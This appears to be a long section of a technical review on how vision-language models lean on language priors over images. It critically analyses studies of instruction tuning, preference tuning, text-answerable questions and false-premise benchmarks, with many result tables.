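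The same arithmetic also works against the prior, because a model that predicts yellow bananas gets its largest gradients from green ones. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, call the ordinary loss "prior-averse" for this reason. They compared it with a loss of −p, which has a gradient of p(1 − p) and so gives little weight to tokens with very low predicted probability. In mathematics, where the models had already learned a lot, the alternative raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.67 to 36.51. On unfamiliar text puzzles, the ordinary loss did better. These experiments used only text, but the formula implies that the alternative would be a poor choice for images that contradict the prior, because it would cut the gradient for a correct token with probability 0.05 to a twentieth of its ordinary size.

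The ordinary loss therefore does not favour the prior as such, but a model learns little about using the image from answers that text already predicts. How well it learns to use the image depends largely on how often the training data contain answers that text does not predict. A word can also produce a large gradient without helping the model learn to use the image. For example, the choice between "photo" and "picture" at the start of a caption is hard to predict, and the image does not determine it.

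Li, Su and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *VISTA*, that the image's share of the information about the next token falls to zero as the answer gets longer. Their proof has a gap, because it caps the image's contribution at the entropy of the next token, which is the total uncertainty about it, but lets the preceding text's contribution grow without limit. The same entropy also caps the text's contribution. A longer text contains more information in total, but it cannot remove more uncertainty about one token than there was. The weaker claim, that the earlier words of an answer often make the later ones easy to guess, is plausible without a proof.

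### Greedy learning in earlier networks

Researchers noticed before the current generation of models that a network with two kinds of input may learn to use only one. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that such a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest, and then stops learning from the other. To measure this, they compared accuracy with and without information from the second input:

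utilisation of the second input = (accuracy with both − accuracy with the first alone) / accuracy with both

A network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth data had a utilisation of 0.63 for depth when colour was available, but only 0.01 for colour when depth was available.

Wu and colleagues' clearest example used handwritten digits, each shown as a grey image and a coloured one. Colour was a strong clue to the digit in the training set but not in the test set. A network trained only on the grey images scored 99.14 per cent, while one trained on both scored 45.26 per cent. Once the network could predict the training labels from colour, little gradient was left for learning shapes. Adding training steps that sped up learning from the neglected input raised the score to 91.01 per cent. When a network received the same image twice, it relied on both copies equally on average,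 so the imbalance came from the difference between the inputs.

These were small classifiers, most of them trained from random weights, and none took language as input. The comparison with vision-language models is suggestive because their language backbone can already predict text when image training begins, which gives prediction from text a large head start. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) still attributes this kind of imbalance to the shared loss. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025) tracked weight changes in a large vision-language model and found that the backbone changed more on some tasks and the vision encoder on others, so the head start does not settle how training proceeds.

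### Gains with and without the image

Chen and Li measured the two routes directly while tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on its usual instruction data. They compared the model during training, π, with a reference copy saved before instruction tuning began, π_ref:

R = log [π(y|x,v) / π_ref(y|x,v)]

B = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

R is the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer when the model has the image. B, which Chen and Li define as language bias, is the gain without the image. R and B were nearly equal throughout training, and Chen and Li conclude that text drives the model's improvement.

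They then repeated the measurement during preference tuning. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a preferred and a rejected answer, and the reference is the model before this stage. With R as defined above, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (R_preferred − R_rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one. To make training more stable, Chen and Li added a margin term, −log σ(β × R_preferred), which rewards raising the probability of the preferred answer.

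On RLHF-V, which has about 5,700 human-annotated preference pairs, B for the preferred answers rose above R. Text-only gains also appeared with another dataset, VLFeedback, and with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the newer model, R and B for preferred answers were further apart, which Chen and Li interpret as less reliance on text. *mDPO* (2024) had already reported that multimodal preference tuning tends to overlook the image.

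### What equal gains mean

Subtracting B from R gives

R − B = log [π(y|x,v) / π(y|x)] − log [π_ref(y|x,v) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is the change in the image's contribution, the second term of the split. If the two curves coincide, that contribution has stayed the same.

For example, suppose tuning raises the probability of an answer from 0.10 to 0.60 with the image, and from 0.05 to 0.30 without it. Both probabilities rise sixfold, so R and B both equal ln 6, or about 1.79. The image doubles the probability both before and after tuning. This improvement is "text-driven" in the sense that the first term accounts for all of it, but the model does not use the image any less.

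On other scales, the image matters more after tuning in this example. It raises the answer's probability by 5 percentage points before tuning and by 30 after. In odds, the scale that Bayes' rule uses, its effect rises from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 3.5. The scales disagree partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the better a model predicts an answer from text, the less the image can multiply that answer's probability. The choice of scale matters most for short answers, because the total probability of a long answer is tiny, and for tiny probabilities the odds and the probability are almost the same.

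Long answers have a different problem. R and B add up the gains on every token, so routine wording can hide a change in the image's contribution. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and 45 of them are routine wording that gains 0.4 each with or without the image. The other five depend on the image, and gain 0.7 each with it and 0.4 without it. R is then 21.5 and B is 20, so their curves would look almost identical. Yet the image's contribution has risen by 0.3 on each of those five tokens, which multiplies its combined effect on them by about 4.5.

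Much of what a model learns in instruction tuning is of this routine kind, such as answering some questions with one word or beginning a description with "The image features". Han and colleagues say that a first round of tuning without images helps partly because the model learns the format before it concentrates on vision. They also suggest that this round strengthens shortcuts that rely on the model's existing knowledge, which would make some of what raises B harmful.

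The reference model makes the text-only gain look even larger. Alignment trains only LLaVA's connector, so without an image the reference is Vicuna, the original chat model. If Vicuna is asked to describe a picture it has not received, it may well reply that there is no picture. Instruction tuning teaches the model to write a description anyway, which raises B sharply even if the model's expectations about the world stay the same. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* that vision-language models lose accuracy without an image, give unreliable confidence estimates and do not behave like their original backbones.

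The text-only likelihood also includes information that came from the image. Chen and Li compute each token's text-only probability given the earlier words of the correct answer, and the person who wrote that answer had seen the picture. For example, almost any language model predicts "surfboard" after "a man in a wetsuit is riding a wave on a", but those earlier words already describe the picture.

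The result for preference tuning is stronger evidence, because B rose above R. The image's contribution to the preferred answers fell. But DPO trains the model to tell two answers apart, so the change for the rejected answer also matters. If the image's contribution fell by 1 for the preferred answer and by 3 for the rejected one, the image would separate the two better than before. Chen and Li plot both kinds of answer but draw their conclusion from the preferred ones.

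### Accuracy with and without the visual input

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* that a video model can get better at answering from text alone while using the video either more or less. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose which action a short clip shows, after removing every question that the untuned model could answer from the text alone in three attempts. They tested the model on held-out questions of the same kind and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written options.

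| Test | Model | With video (%) | Text only (%) | Added by the video (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Before tuning | 49.1 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Same kind of question | After tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | Before tuning | 61.1 | 21.3 | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | After tuning | 61.1 | 38.3 | 22.8 |

On questions like those in training, the model learned to guess from the text and also gained more from the video. On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17 points, but accuracy with the video did not improve. Training therefore increased the model's use of the video on familiar kinds of questions but reduced it on Perception Test, and testing only on the training distribution would have missed the reduction.

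The filtering somewhat exaggerates the rise in text-only accuracy because it leaves questions that the untuned model tends to get wrong, and a model that only guessed differently would score higher on them. That cannot explain all of the rise, because the tuned model was far above chance without the video on the original kind of question. All seven models that Shin and colleagues tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, learned to answer at least a fifth more of these questions from text alone, and the effect appeared with only 1,000 training examples. When the team blocked much of this learning, accuracy with the video still rose nearly as much, so the models did not need the text shortcut to improve.

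Training without images can also improve answers that depend on images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers instead of raising the probability of a given text. Accuracy with real test images started at 17.5 per cent and rose by 23.8 points after training with the real images and by 12.5 after training with plain grey ones. When the team removed the test images, no version gained more than 5 points, so most of the grey-trained model's gain depended on having the image at test time. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training with grey images produced 78 per cent of the gain from training with real ones.

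So improving through text does not always make a model use the image less. How much a model learns from images also depends on the task. Ye and colleagues built problems in which the model had to find an unnamed point in a plot, such as the lowest one, before it could answer. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, training on grey images gave almost none of the improvement.

### A regulariser for instruction tuning

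Chen and Li's first intervention, Language Bias Regularization, penalises any change in the text-only likelihood of the training answers:

loss = ordinary loss + α × |B|

They set α to 0.00001. An answer with B = 50 then adds only 0.0005 to the loss, but the term still has an effect. With α a hundred times smaller, it has almost none.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores improved on 14 of 16 general benchmarks and fell slightly on the other two. On tests scored as percentages, most changes were below one point. The largest were on VizWiz, questions from blind people about their surroundings (50.1 to 54.0), and ScienceQA, school science questions (66.8 to 69.4). LLaVA-NeXT-3B's VizWiz score also rose by four points. The tables give no margins of error, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

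Chen and Li also tried other ways of controlling the text-only likelihood. One was a contrastive loss, −log σ(R − B), which directly rewards growth in the image's contribution. Another used an approximation of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. MME and COCO captions use their own scoring scales, and the other rows are percentages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary tuning | Language Bias Regularization | Contrastive loss | KL penalty |
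|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1490 | 1525 | 1501 | 1469 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| MMStar | 33.6 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| OCRBench | 31.6 | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| TextVQA | 45.8 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| COCO captions | 110.6 | 112.1 | 111.8 | 110.7 |

The contrastive loss did better than the regulariser only on ScienceQA, though it should have worked best overall if the main fault of ordinary tuning were that the image's contribution does not grow. ScienceQA also improved by about 2 to 3 points under every variant, including the KL penalty, which lowered four of the other five scores and left the fifth about the same. A simpler explanation for the ScienceQA gain is that all of these terms limit how far the backbone drifts from its original state, so it retains more of what it learned from text. The regulariser may help by protecting the language model's knowledge, which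 is nearly the opposite of weakening its prior.

A model can also satisfy the regulariser without relying more on what the image shows. It could keep its old behaviour when there is no image and apply everything it has learned, including new text shortcuts, when there is one. B would then stay low and R would rise. The difference between them measures how much the answer depends on having any image, and a model might gain just as much from the wrong one, so a mismatched image would be a better control than no image.

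The results on hallucination, meaning statements that the image contradicts or does not support, were modest. On Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that are not in the image, the share of responses with such an object fell from 54.7 to 52.2 per cent, and the share of all object mentions that were wrong fell from 27.6 to 26.7 per cent. But elsewhere in the paper the same untreated model scores 53.6 and 25.2, and compared with those figures the share of wrong mentions rose. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the hallucination rate fell from 59 to 57 per cent.

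Chen and Li blame the benchmarks. Object HalBench can penalise a model for correctly describing a stove that is missing from the list of objects, and the GPT-4 judge compares answers with reference text without access to the image. These faults are real, but Chen and Li use the same two benchmarks as evidence for their second intervention.

Two further experiments were meant to show that the training objective is the cause. In the first, freezing the vision encoder of LLaVA-NeXT-3B lowered most scores but hardly changed the curve for B. The encoder's ability to learn is therefore an unlikely cause, but both runs used the same objective and data, so comparing them cannot show which of those two is responsible. In the second, Chen and Li added 160,000 human-written captions to the tuning data, and the regulariser still helped. On VizWiz, the captions alone raised the score from 50.1 to 57.6,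 and adding the regulariser raised it to 59.9. With the original data, the regulariser had raised the score only to 54.0, so adding the captions improved it more than changing the loss did.

### A penalty for preference tuning

The second intervention, Language Bias Penalty, is for preference tuning. Because the model already has text habits from the earlier stage, Chen and Li wanted to push B below zero instead of holding it near zero. They added this term to DPO with the margin term, with a weight of 1:

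penalty = −log σ(−β × B)

With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 when B is 0, 2.13 when B is 20 and 0.13 when B is −20. The curve flattens as B falls below 0, so the penalty gradually loses its effect on training. The slope never exceeds β, which helps keep training stable.

Chen and Li trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on RLHF-V. The figures are percentages of responses with a hallucination, so lower is better. AMBER is a third hallucination benchmark, and its figures here come from image descriptions.

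| Model and benchmark | Before preference tuning | DPO | DPO with margin term | With Language Bias Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMHalBench | 59 | 66 | 54 | 43 |
| 7B, AMBER | 39.1 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| 7B, Object HalBench | 53.6 | 11.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| 13B, MMHalBench | 55 | 53 | 46 | 42 |
| 13B, AMBER | 37.3 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 46.3 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 10.7 |

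The fairest comparison is with DPO plus the margin term, which differs only in lacking the penalty. Adding the penalty improved all six results, by 3 to 11 points. On AMBER, the 7B version still mentioned 53.2 per cent of the objects present, compared with 53.6 without the penalty, so the improvement did not come from describing less. The penalty helped more in long answers. When Chen and Li prompted for descriptions of different lengths, the hallucination rate at 32 tokens was 6.8 per cent with ordinary preference tuning and 6.6 with the penalty. At 128 tokens, the rates were 24.6 and 19.4 per cent.

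The advantage was smaller with other data and models. On 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, the penalty lowered the 7B model's MMHalBench rate from 47 to 46 per cent and its AMBER rate from 31.2 to 30.5. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's MMHalBench rate was 44 per cent before tuning, 49 after DPO and 46 with the penalty. Its AMBER rate fell from 52.8 to 28.3 with the penalty, but the share of objects it mentioned also fell, from 69.5 to 58.0 per cent. For this model, the penalty mainly limited the damage from preference tuning, which may have been unnecessary.

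Chen and Li write that the penalty preserves general ability. This holds relative to DPO plus the margin term, which scored nearly the same on eight benchmarks. But the 7B model's score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0 after instruction tuning to 57.3 after preference tuning with the penalty, and its MME score fell from 1490 to 1117. If Chen and Li scored both sets of results in the same way, preference tuning considerably reduced the model's general ability despite the penalty.

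The penalty was the only change, so it probably caused the drop in hallucinations on RLHF-V. This supports part of the causal claim, since limiting text-only gains made the models' descriptions more accurate. It does not show that those gains caused the original hallucinations, because the untuned LLaVA models hallucinated more than the preference-tuned ones on most of these tests, before making any of the text-only gains that the penalty suppresses.

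### Errors counted by people

Chen and Li distrusted the automated tests, so they also had three trained annotators check descriptions of 100 COCO photographs. The annotators counted mentions of objects that were not in the photographs and errors in attributes, states, numbers, actions and relations, and a majority vote decided each final count. All four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B produced descriptions of similar length.

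| Version | Average length | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 114.5 | 155 |
| With Language Bias Regularization | 118.3 | 121 |
| DPO | 116.8 | 137 |
| With Language Bias Penalty | 117.4 | 83 |

The regulariser reduced errors by 22 per cent, a much clearer improvement than in the automated tests. The penalty left 39 per cent fewer errors than DPO. DPO alone reduced invented objects but increased nearly every other kind of error, which Chen and Li attribute to the model copying the wording of preferred answers. They do not say whether the annotators knew which version had produced each description.

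The annotators also did not record whether the model's prior would predict each error. In one of Chen and Li's examples, the model without the penalty added a fire hydrant to a street scene with a yellow bus. A model could have learned to expect hydrants on American streets from books and web pages. But it could also have learned this from COCO, which supplies many of the images in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data and labels fire hydrants as one of its 80 object types.

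## What visual instruction data teaches

LLaVA may have learned from its visual instruction data to associate American streets with fire hydrants. If so, that data is a source of language priors as well as a possible way to reduce them. The early data sets give some reason to suspect this, because the model that wrote their answers had no access to the photographs.

### Answers from a writer without the images

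*Visual Instruction Tuning* describes how the LLaVA team used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write instruction data. For each COCO photograph, they gave it captions and the name and coordinates of each labelled object. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers in the tone of an assistant looking at the picture. At this step, people contributed only a few hand-made examples in the prompt. The result was 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of "complex reasoning".

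One photograph shows people with luggage beside a black car in an underground garage. In GPT-4's description, three people are all working together to pack the car. The captions mention people packing, but not whether all three took part, so that detail is a guess. The reasoning question for the same picture is what challenge these people face, and the answer is fitting everything into the car. A model could work this out just from recognising people, suitcases and a car. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes the reasoning examples, nearly half of the set, as being more about what an image implies than what it contains.

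The training loss applies to GPT-4's guesses just as it does to the rest of an answer. Suppose the annotations mention a banana but not its colour, and GPT-4 writes "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the example is harmless but teaches the model little about reading colour from an image. If the banana is green, training rewards the model for prior override. If the image doesn't settle the question, as with the reason for a trip, the model learns to state a likely guess as fact. Such gaps must have been common, since Kamath and colleagues found that captions leave out most counts and positions. GPT-4 fills them from its own priors, so a model can acquire a prior from text that its own backbone was never trained on.

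*To See is to Believe* (2023) gives examples of incorrect answers in LLaVA's data. To address this, it used GPT-4V, which receives the image itself, to write new data for a model with the same architecture as LLaVA-1.5. *SVIT* (2023) kept the text-only method but scaled it up to 4.2 million examples and used richer annotations, including descriptions of separate regions of each image. Better annotations leave a text-only model less to guess, but it still can't check its answers against the image.

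### Questions that text can answer

Some newer data sets consist of questions with known correct answers, which leaves less room for invention. Video-R1-260K, a 2025 set for reinforcement learning, contains 116,248 questions about videos and 146,823 about images. But the wording can reveal the answer. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini only the questions and answer options from this set, and it got 30.9 per cent right.

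A model has at least four ways to answer a visual question correctly without seeing the image. The wording may contain a hint, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after decoration and one option is that it becomes more colourful. General knowledge may be enough, such as knowing that people climbing down a cliff usually rely on a rope. The model can also rule out absurd options, such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor instead of into the wok. Finally, it may guess a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, and happen to be right.

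Some of the 30.9 per cent is luck. If every question had four options, blind guessing would score 25 per cent, and a score of 30.9 per cent would mean that only about 8 per cent of the answers could be worked out from the text (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.31). The true share is higher if many questions have more options or none. Zhang and colleagues rotated the order of the options and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results agreed 97 per cent of the time. A preference for a particular letter therefore probably does not explain the score, but a model that picks the same option wherever it appears can still be right by luck.

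Models learn to guess from these questions because the reward depends on the final answer. A model that says "a rope" without watching the video gets the same reward as one that gives the same answer after watching it.

### What happens without the perception examples

Tuning data clearly teaches models more than how to guess. Han and colleagues tested this by removing parts of Cambrian-7M, an instruction set with about 5 million image examples. A vision-language model sorted these into 1.8 million perception examples, 0.6 million reasoning examples and 2.6 million others. They then tuned models with all, half or none of the perception or reasoning examples, keeping the rest of the data.

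With the full data, the model scored 37.98 per cent on general questions, 25.75 on questions that need knowledge, 17.74 on reading text and charts, and 43.48 on vision-centric tasks. Removing the perception examples lowered scores most on general questions and on reading text and charts. Removing the reasoning examples had little effect on those two groups and a modest effect on the other two. Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text pretraining, while perception depends more on instruction tuning.

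The part about perception is better supported, but the team removed three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples, so one would expect part of the larger drop from the numbers alone. The knowledge score was also close to what guessing among four options would give, so it had little room to fall. The labels are odd too, because the sorting prompt defined perception as questions that need "visual speculation or interpretation" and put standard visual analysis under "others". Much of the ordinary visual training therefore stayed in every version. Even so, tuning evidently supplies some visual skill that the backbone lacks. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the added skill made the models rely less on their priors.

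### A first round without images

Han and colleagues also tried the opposite. Before the normal round of instruction tuning, they added a round with the images withheld. They applied this "blind" tuning to both of their trillion-token models, one trained on the text mixture that was best for language and the other on the balanced mixture.

| Questions | Language mixture | With blind tuning | Balanced mixture | With blind tuning |
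|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 48.16 | 49.59 | 50.90 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 30.30 | 29.02 | 31.25 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 20.77 | 23.63 | 22.60 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 47.01 | 46.59 | 47.32 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.20 | 38.64 | 39.56 |

Reading got worse after the extra round, while knowledge questions, which a model can often answer from what it already knows, gained the most. If the round had only taught the answer format, reading should have improved too. This pattern fits Han and colleagues' suggestion that blind tuning strengthens shortcuts. The evidence is indirect, though. The blind-tuned models had more training than the others, and a fairer comparison would have given the other models a second round with images. The team also didn't test the finished models without images, which would have shown how much of the gain came from shortcuts.

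They advise against blind tuning as a standard practice because a model should notice when an image is missing, and many don't. In an appendix, they asked a range of 2025 models two multiple-choice questions about non-existent images. On the first, 12 of 14 models picked an answer, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b pointed out that they had no image. Six of the 12 chose "a person's arm", so the models seem to share a prior about what pictures contain. On the second question, Claude Opus 4.1 described a street with buildings and trees.

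Visual instruction tuning cannot be the only explanation for this behaviour, because the models that answered include Kimi K2 and QwQ-32B, which are text-only and had no such tuning. Tuning may still contribute, since Chen and Li found that it raises the text-only likelihood of answers. The first question also required a single phrase as the answer, which makes a model less likely to object. Two questions are too few to estimate how common the behaviour is.

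### Keeping only the questions that need the video

If text-answerable questions teach guessing, a model should do better without them. Zhang and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly from text, which left 181,710 of the 263,071. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remainder with a version of GRPO, the method that favours answers scoring above the average of their group. These are the results with 64 frames from each video, in per cent:

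| Training | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU | Average | Average on questions that need the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the original model | 62.3 | 46.6 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| Full set | 61.2 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 42.9 |
| Filtered set | 63.4 | 49.4 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 47.9 |

The model trained on the filtered set scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on the full set. The gap was 4.8 points with 16 frames and 4.6 points with 32. Training on the full set was worse than no further training.

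However, the two models differ in more than the filter. Video-R1, the model trained on the full set, first went through supervised training on 165,000 other examples. Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage for their own model. In their tests, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with supervised fine-tuning scored 55.4 on MMVU, 7.2 points below the original, so this stage may explain much of Video-R1's low score there. MMVU accounts for two-thirds of the 6.2-point gap. It is also the benchmark on which GPT-5 did best without the video, so a higher score on it is weak evidence of better use of video.

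Filtering may also have helped by removing easy questions. If all of the model's answers to a question are correct, none scores above the group average, so the model learns almost nothing from that question. Training on a random subset of the same size, and on one matched for difficulty, would show whether the benefit comes from selecting questions that need video.

Training on the filtered set raised scores over the original model by about as much on all questions (2.2 to 2.4 points) as on those that need the video (1.6 to 3.2), which suggests a general improvement more than a shift from text to video. The questions that need the video come closer to testing prior override than most benchmarks do, because GPT-5-mini got them wrong from text alone, so the answer that text suggests is often incorrect. But the scores don't show how often a model's wrong answer was the one it would have given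 without the video, so we can't tell from them whether filtering reduces override.

### Tuning mostly with text

The success of blind tuning raises the question of how many images instruction tuning needs. Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, kept the number of examples at 186,000 and varied how many were text only. The text examples came from a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, and the image examples from one of 187 visual tasks. The backbones were base versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Tu and colleagues first trained a connector for each backbone on LLaVA-1.5's caption data. These are average scores on visual and text benchmarks:

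| Share of text-only examples | 3B, visual | 3B, text | 8B, visual | 8B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 42.6 | 58.8 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| 0% | 57.6 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| 6% (as in LLaVA-1.5) | 57.5 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| 25% (as in Cambrian) | 58.6 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 67.8 |
| 75% | 59.1 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |
| 100% | 47.0 | 64.9 | 52.6 | 72.1 |

With 75 per cent text, the models trained on about 46,500 image examples and did at least as well on the visual benchmarks as models trained on almost four times as many. Because each image takes up 576 tokens, this also cut the training tokens by nearly half compared with the mixture containing 6 per cent text. Training on text alone still raised the visual scores by 3 to 4 points, but left them far below the scores from mixed data. The models therefore seem to need a modest number of images, but they gained little from more.

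Training on the images probably taught the models, in part, how to respond. Before tuning, on two of the visual benchmarks, both models answered either "yes" to every question or "no" to every question, so any data that stopped this would have raised the average score.

Tu and colleagues did not test counterfactual images, but one of their benchmarks, POPE, is relevant to priors. It asks whether a named object is in a picture, and a model that answers "yes" for any object that would usually be there scores badly. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.2 with 75 per cent text in its tuning data and 80.1 with 6 per cent, and the larger model scored 81.8 and 79.9. More text in tuning did not make the models report more absent objects. The benchmarks left out captioning and reading text in images, so the study may understate the need for image examples. Reading was among the skills that declined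 most when Han and colleagues removed perception data.

### Accepting what the question assumes

Instruction tuning can also weaken visual grounding by teaching a model to go along with the user, a problem that has little to do with learned facts. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark designed to separate this problem from other errors. Each photograph comes with four questions. For a baseball scene, the first three are whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but likely). The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A model passes the fourth only if it rejects the premise that there is a cap.

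The table shows the percentage of correct answers, before and after a round of preference tuning that Khayatan and colleagues designed against these errors.

| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Likely object absent | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| after preference tuning | 84.3 | 95.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
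| after preference tuning | 92.0 | 96.4 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| after preference tuning | 93.9 | 95.9 | 82.2 | 75.3 |

Before the extra tuning, Qwen2-VL correctly reported that the likely object was missing in 85.3 per cent of the images, but rejected the false premise in only 58.0 per cent. So in at least 27 per cent of the images it accepted an object that it called absent when asked directly, an error that poor vision can't explain. For LLaVA-1.5 the figure is at least 52 per cent.

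The way researchers make instruction data suggests a reason. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's questions from a list of what each picture contained, so nearly every question about a cap probably came with a picture that had one. For a model trained on such data, the question itself is good evidence that the picture contains a cap. If 99 in 100 questions about a cap come with a picture of one, the odds of a cap are 99 to 1 before the model uses any information from the picture.

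This remains a hypothesis, because Khayatan and colleagues did not test the models before instruction tuning. A language model trained only on text may also accept a question's premise, since most questions in ordinary writing have true premises. HalluScope also doesn't fully separate the effect of a question's wording from that of learned expectations, because all of its false premises concern objects that are likely to appear in the image. Asking about an unlikely object, such as the logo on a statue that isn't there, would show how much effect the wording has by itself.

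Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, attribute errors on unusual images with neutral questions to "internal corpus bias" from pretraining, and errors on ordinary images with misleading prompts to "external instruction bias" from training models to be helpful. A further test combines unusual images with prompts that support the usual answer. But all 12 models in the study are finished products, so the results don't show which stage of training made them follow the misleading information. The labels describe only whether that information is in the model or in the prompt.

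The effect of the prompt was smaller than the paper's phrase "visual collapse" implies. Adding a misleading prompt to unusual images lowered the models' mean accuracy from 74.4 to 70.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions and from 67.4 to 58.3 per cent on short written answers. The effect varied widely between models. On multiple-choice questions, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 fell from 62.3 to 50.7 per cent, GPT-5.1 hardly changed, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.1 to 95.4 per cent. Some of the lowest scores were for written answers about ordinary images, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.4 per cent. But in that test the prompt was an instruction to explain the scene as if the false statement were true, so a model that did so was doing what the user wanted.

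### Training a model to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues' remedy, HalluVL-DPO, changes the training data more than the training method. They made the pictures with an image generator and checked the contents with an object detector. In most pairs, the model being trained wrote both the preferred and the rejected answer. It produced a grounded answer when the prompt included a correct hint, and mentioned something absent from the picture when the hint was false. For some descriptions, they replaced a sentence with the beginning of a false statement and let the model continue. Another language model created more rejected answers by changing details such as colours in correct ones.

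The loss is the usual DPO loss with a weight on each pair. A language model set the weight at 1 for pairs that say nearly the same thing, 2 for pairs in which both answers accept a false premise but one is better, and 3 for pairs with a clear contrast. Training used 20,000 pairs. In the ablations, only removing the pairs with changed details hurt results on every benchmark.

After the training, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 84.7 per cent of false premises, up from 5.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL also improved, although it was trained on answers that Qwen2-VL had generated. Such training can correct one kind of error without correcting another. SENTINEL, a rival method, reduced the share of LLaVA's descriptions with an invented object from 53 to 9 per cent, but the model still accepted about 95 per cent of false premises.

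The training also makes a model too sceptical, so it more often denies things that are in the image. Before the training, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 94.9 per cent of the objects that were present, and afterwards it recognised 84.3 per cent. Khayatan and colleagues report minimal degradation in the stronger Qwen2-VL, which is true for direct questions about objects. But on CP-Bench, which contains questions with both true and false premises, Qwen2-VL's acceptance of true premises fell from 88.0 to 69.6 per cent. Its rejection of false ones rose from 19.2 to 75.0 per cent, so overall it became better at telling them apart.

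Developers may already have corrected much of this error by other means. Khayatan and colleagues report that a Qwen3-VL model, which had much more extensive post-training, rejected 81.6 per cent of false premises without their method.

### Priors that remain

Models that have learned to resist a misleading prompt can still answer from prior knowledge. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice of three answers, one based on the image, one on the prompt and one on the model's prior. For example, the image shows a drone with eight propellers, the prompt says that it has six, and most drones have four. The researchers first checked that each model gave the usual answer without an image, and could answer correctly when image, prompt and prior agreed.

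| Model | Follows the image (%) | Follows the prompt (%) | Follows the prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

In the Qwen3-VL family, the share of answers that follow the prompt falls from 39.6 to 6.5 per cent as the models get larger, while the share that follow the prior falls only from 42.5 to 29.6 per cent. Lu and colleagues conclude that learned priors are the more common problem, whereas Khayatan and colleagues put more weight on the prompt. The question format probably explains much of the disagreement, because Lu and colleagues list the correct answer among the options, while a HalluScope question about a cap's logo offers no easy way to say that there is no cap. In V-FAT,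 too, misleading prompts did about twice as much damage when the model had to write its own answer.

The figures for following the prior may be too high, because the answer that matched the prior was option A in every test. Option A was also correct in both preliminary checks, so a model that always chose A would pass the checks and then appear to follow its prior every time. Lu and colleagues swapped the positions of the other two answers but never moved the one that matched the prior.

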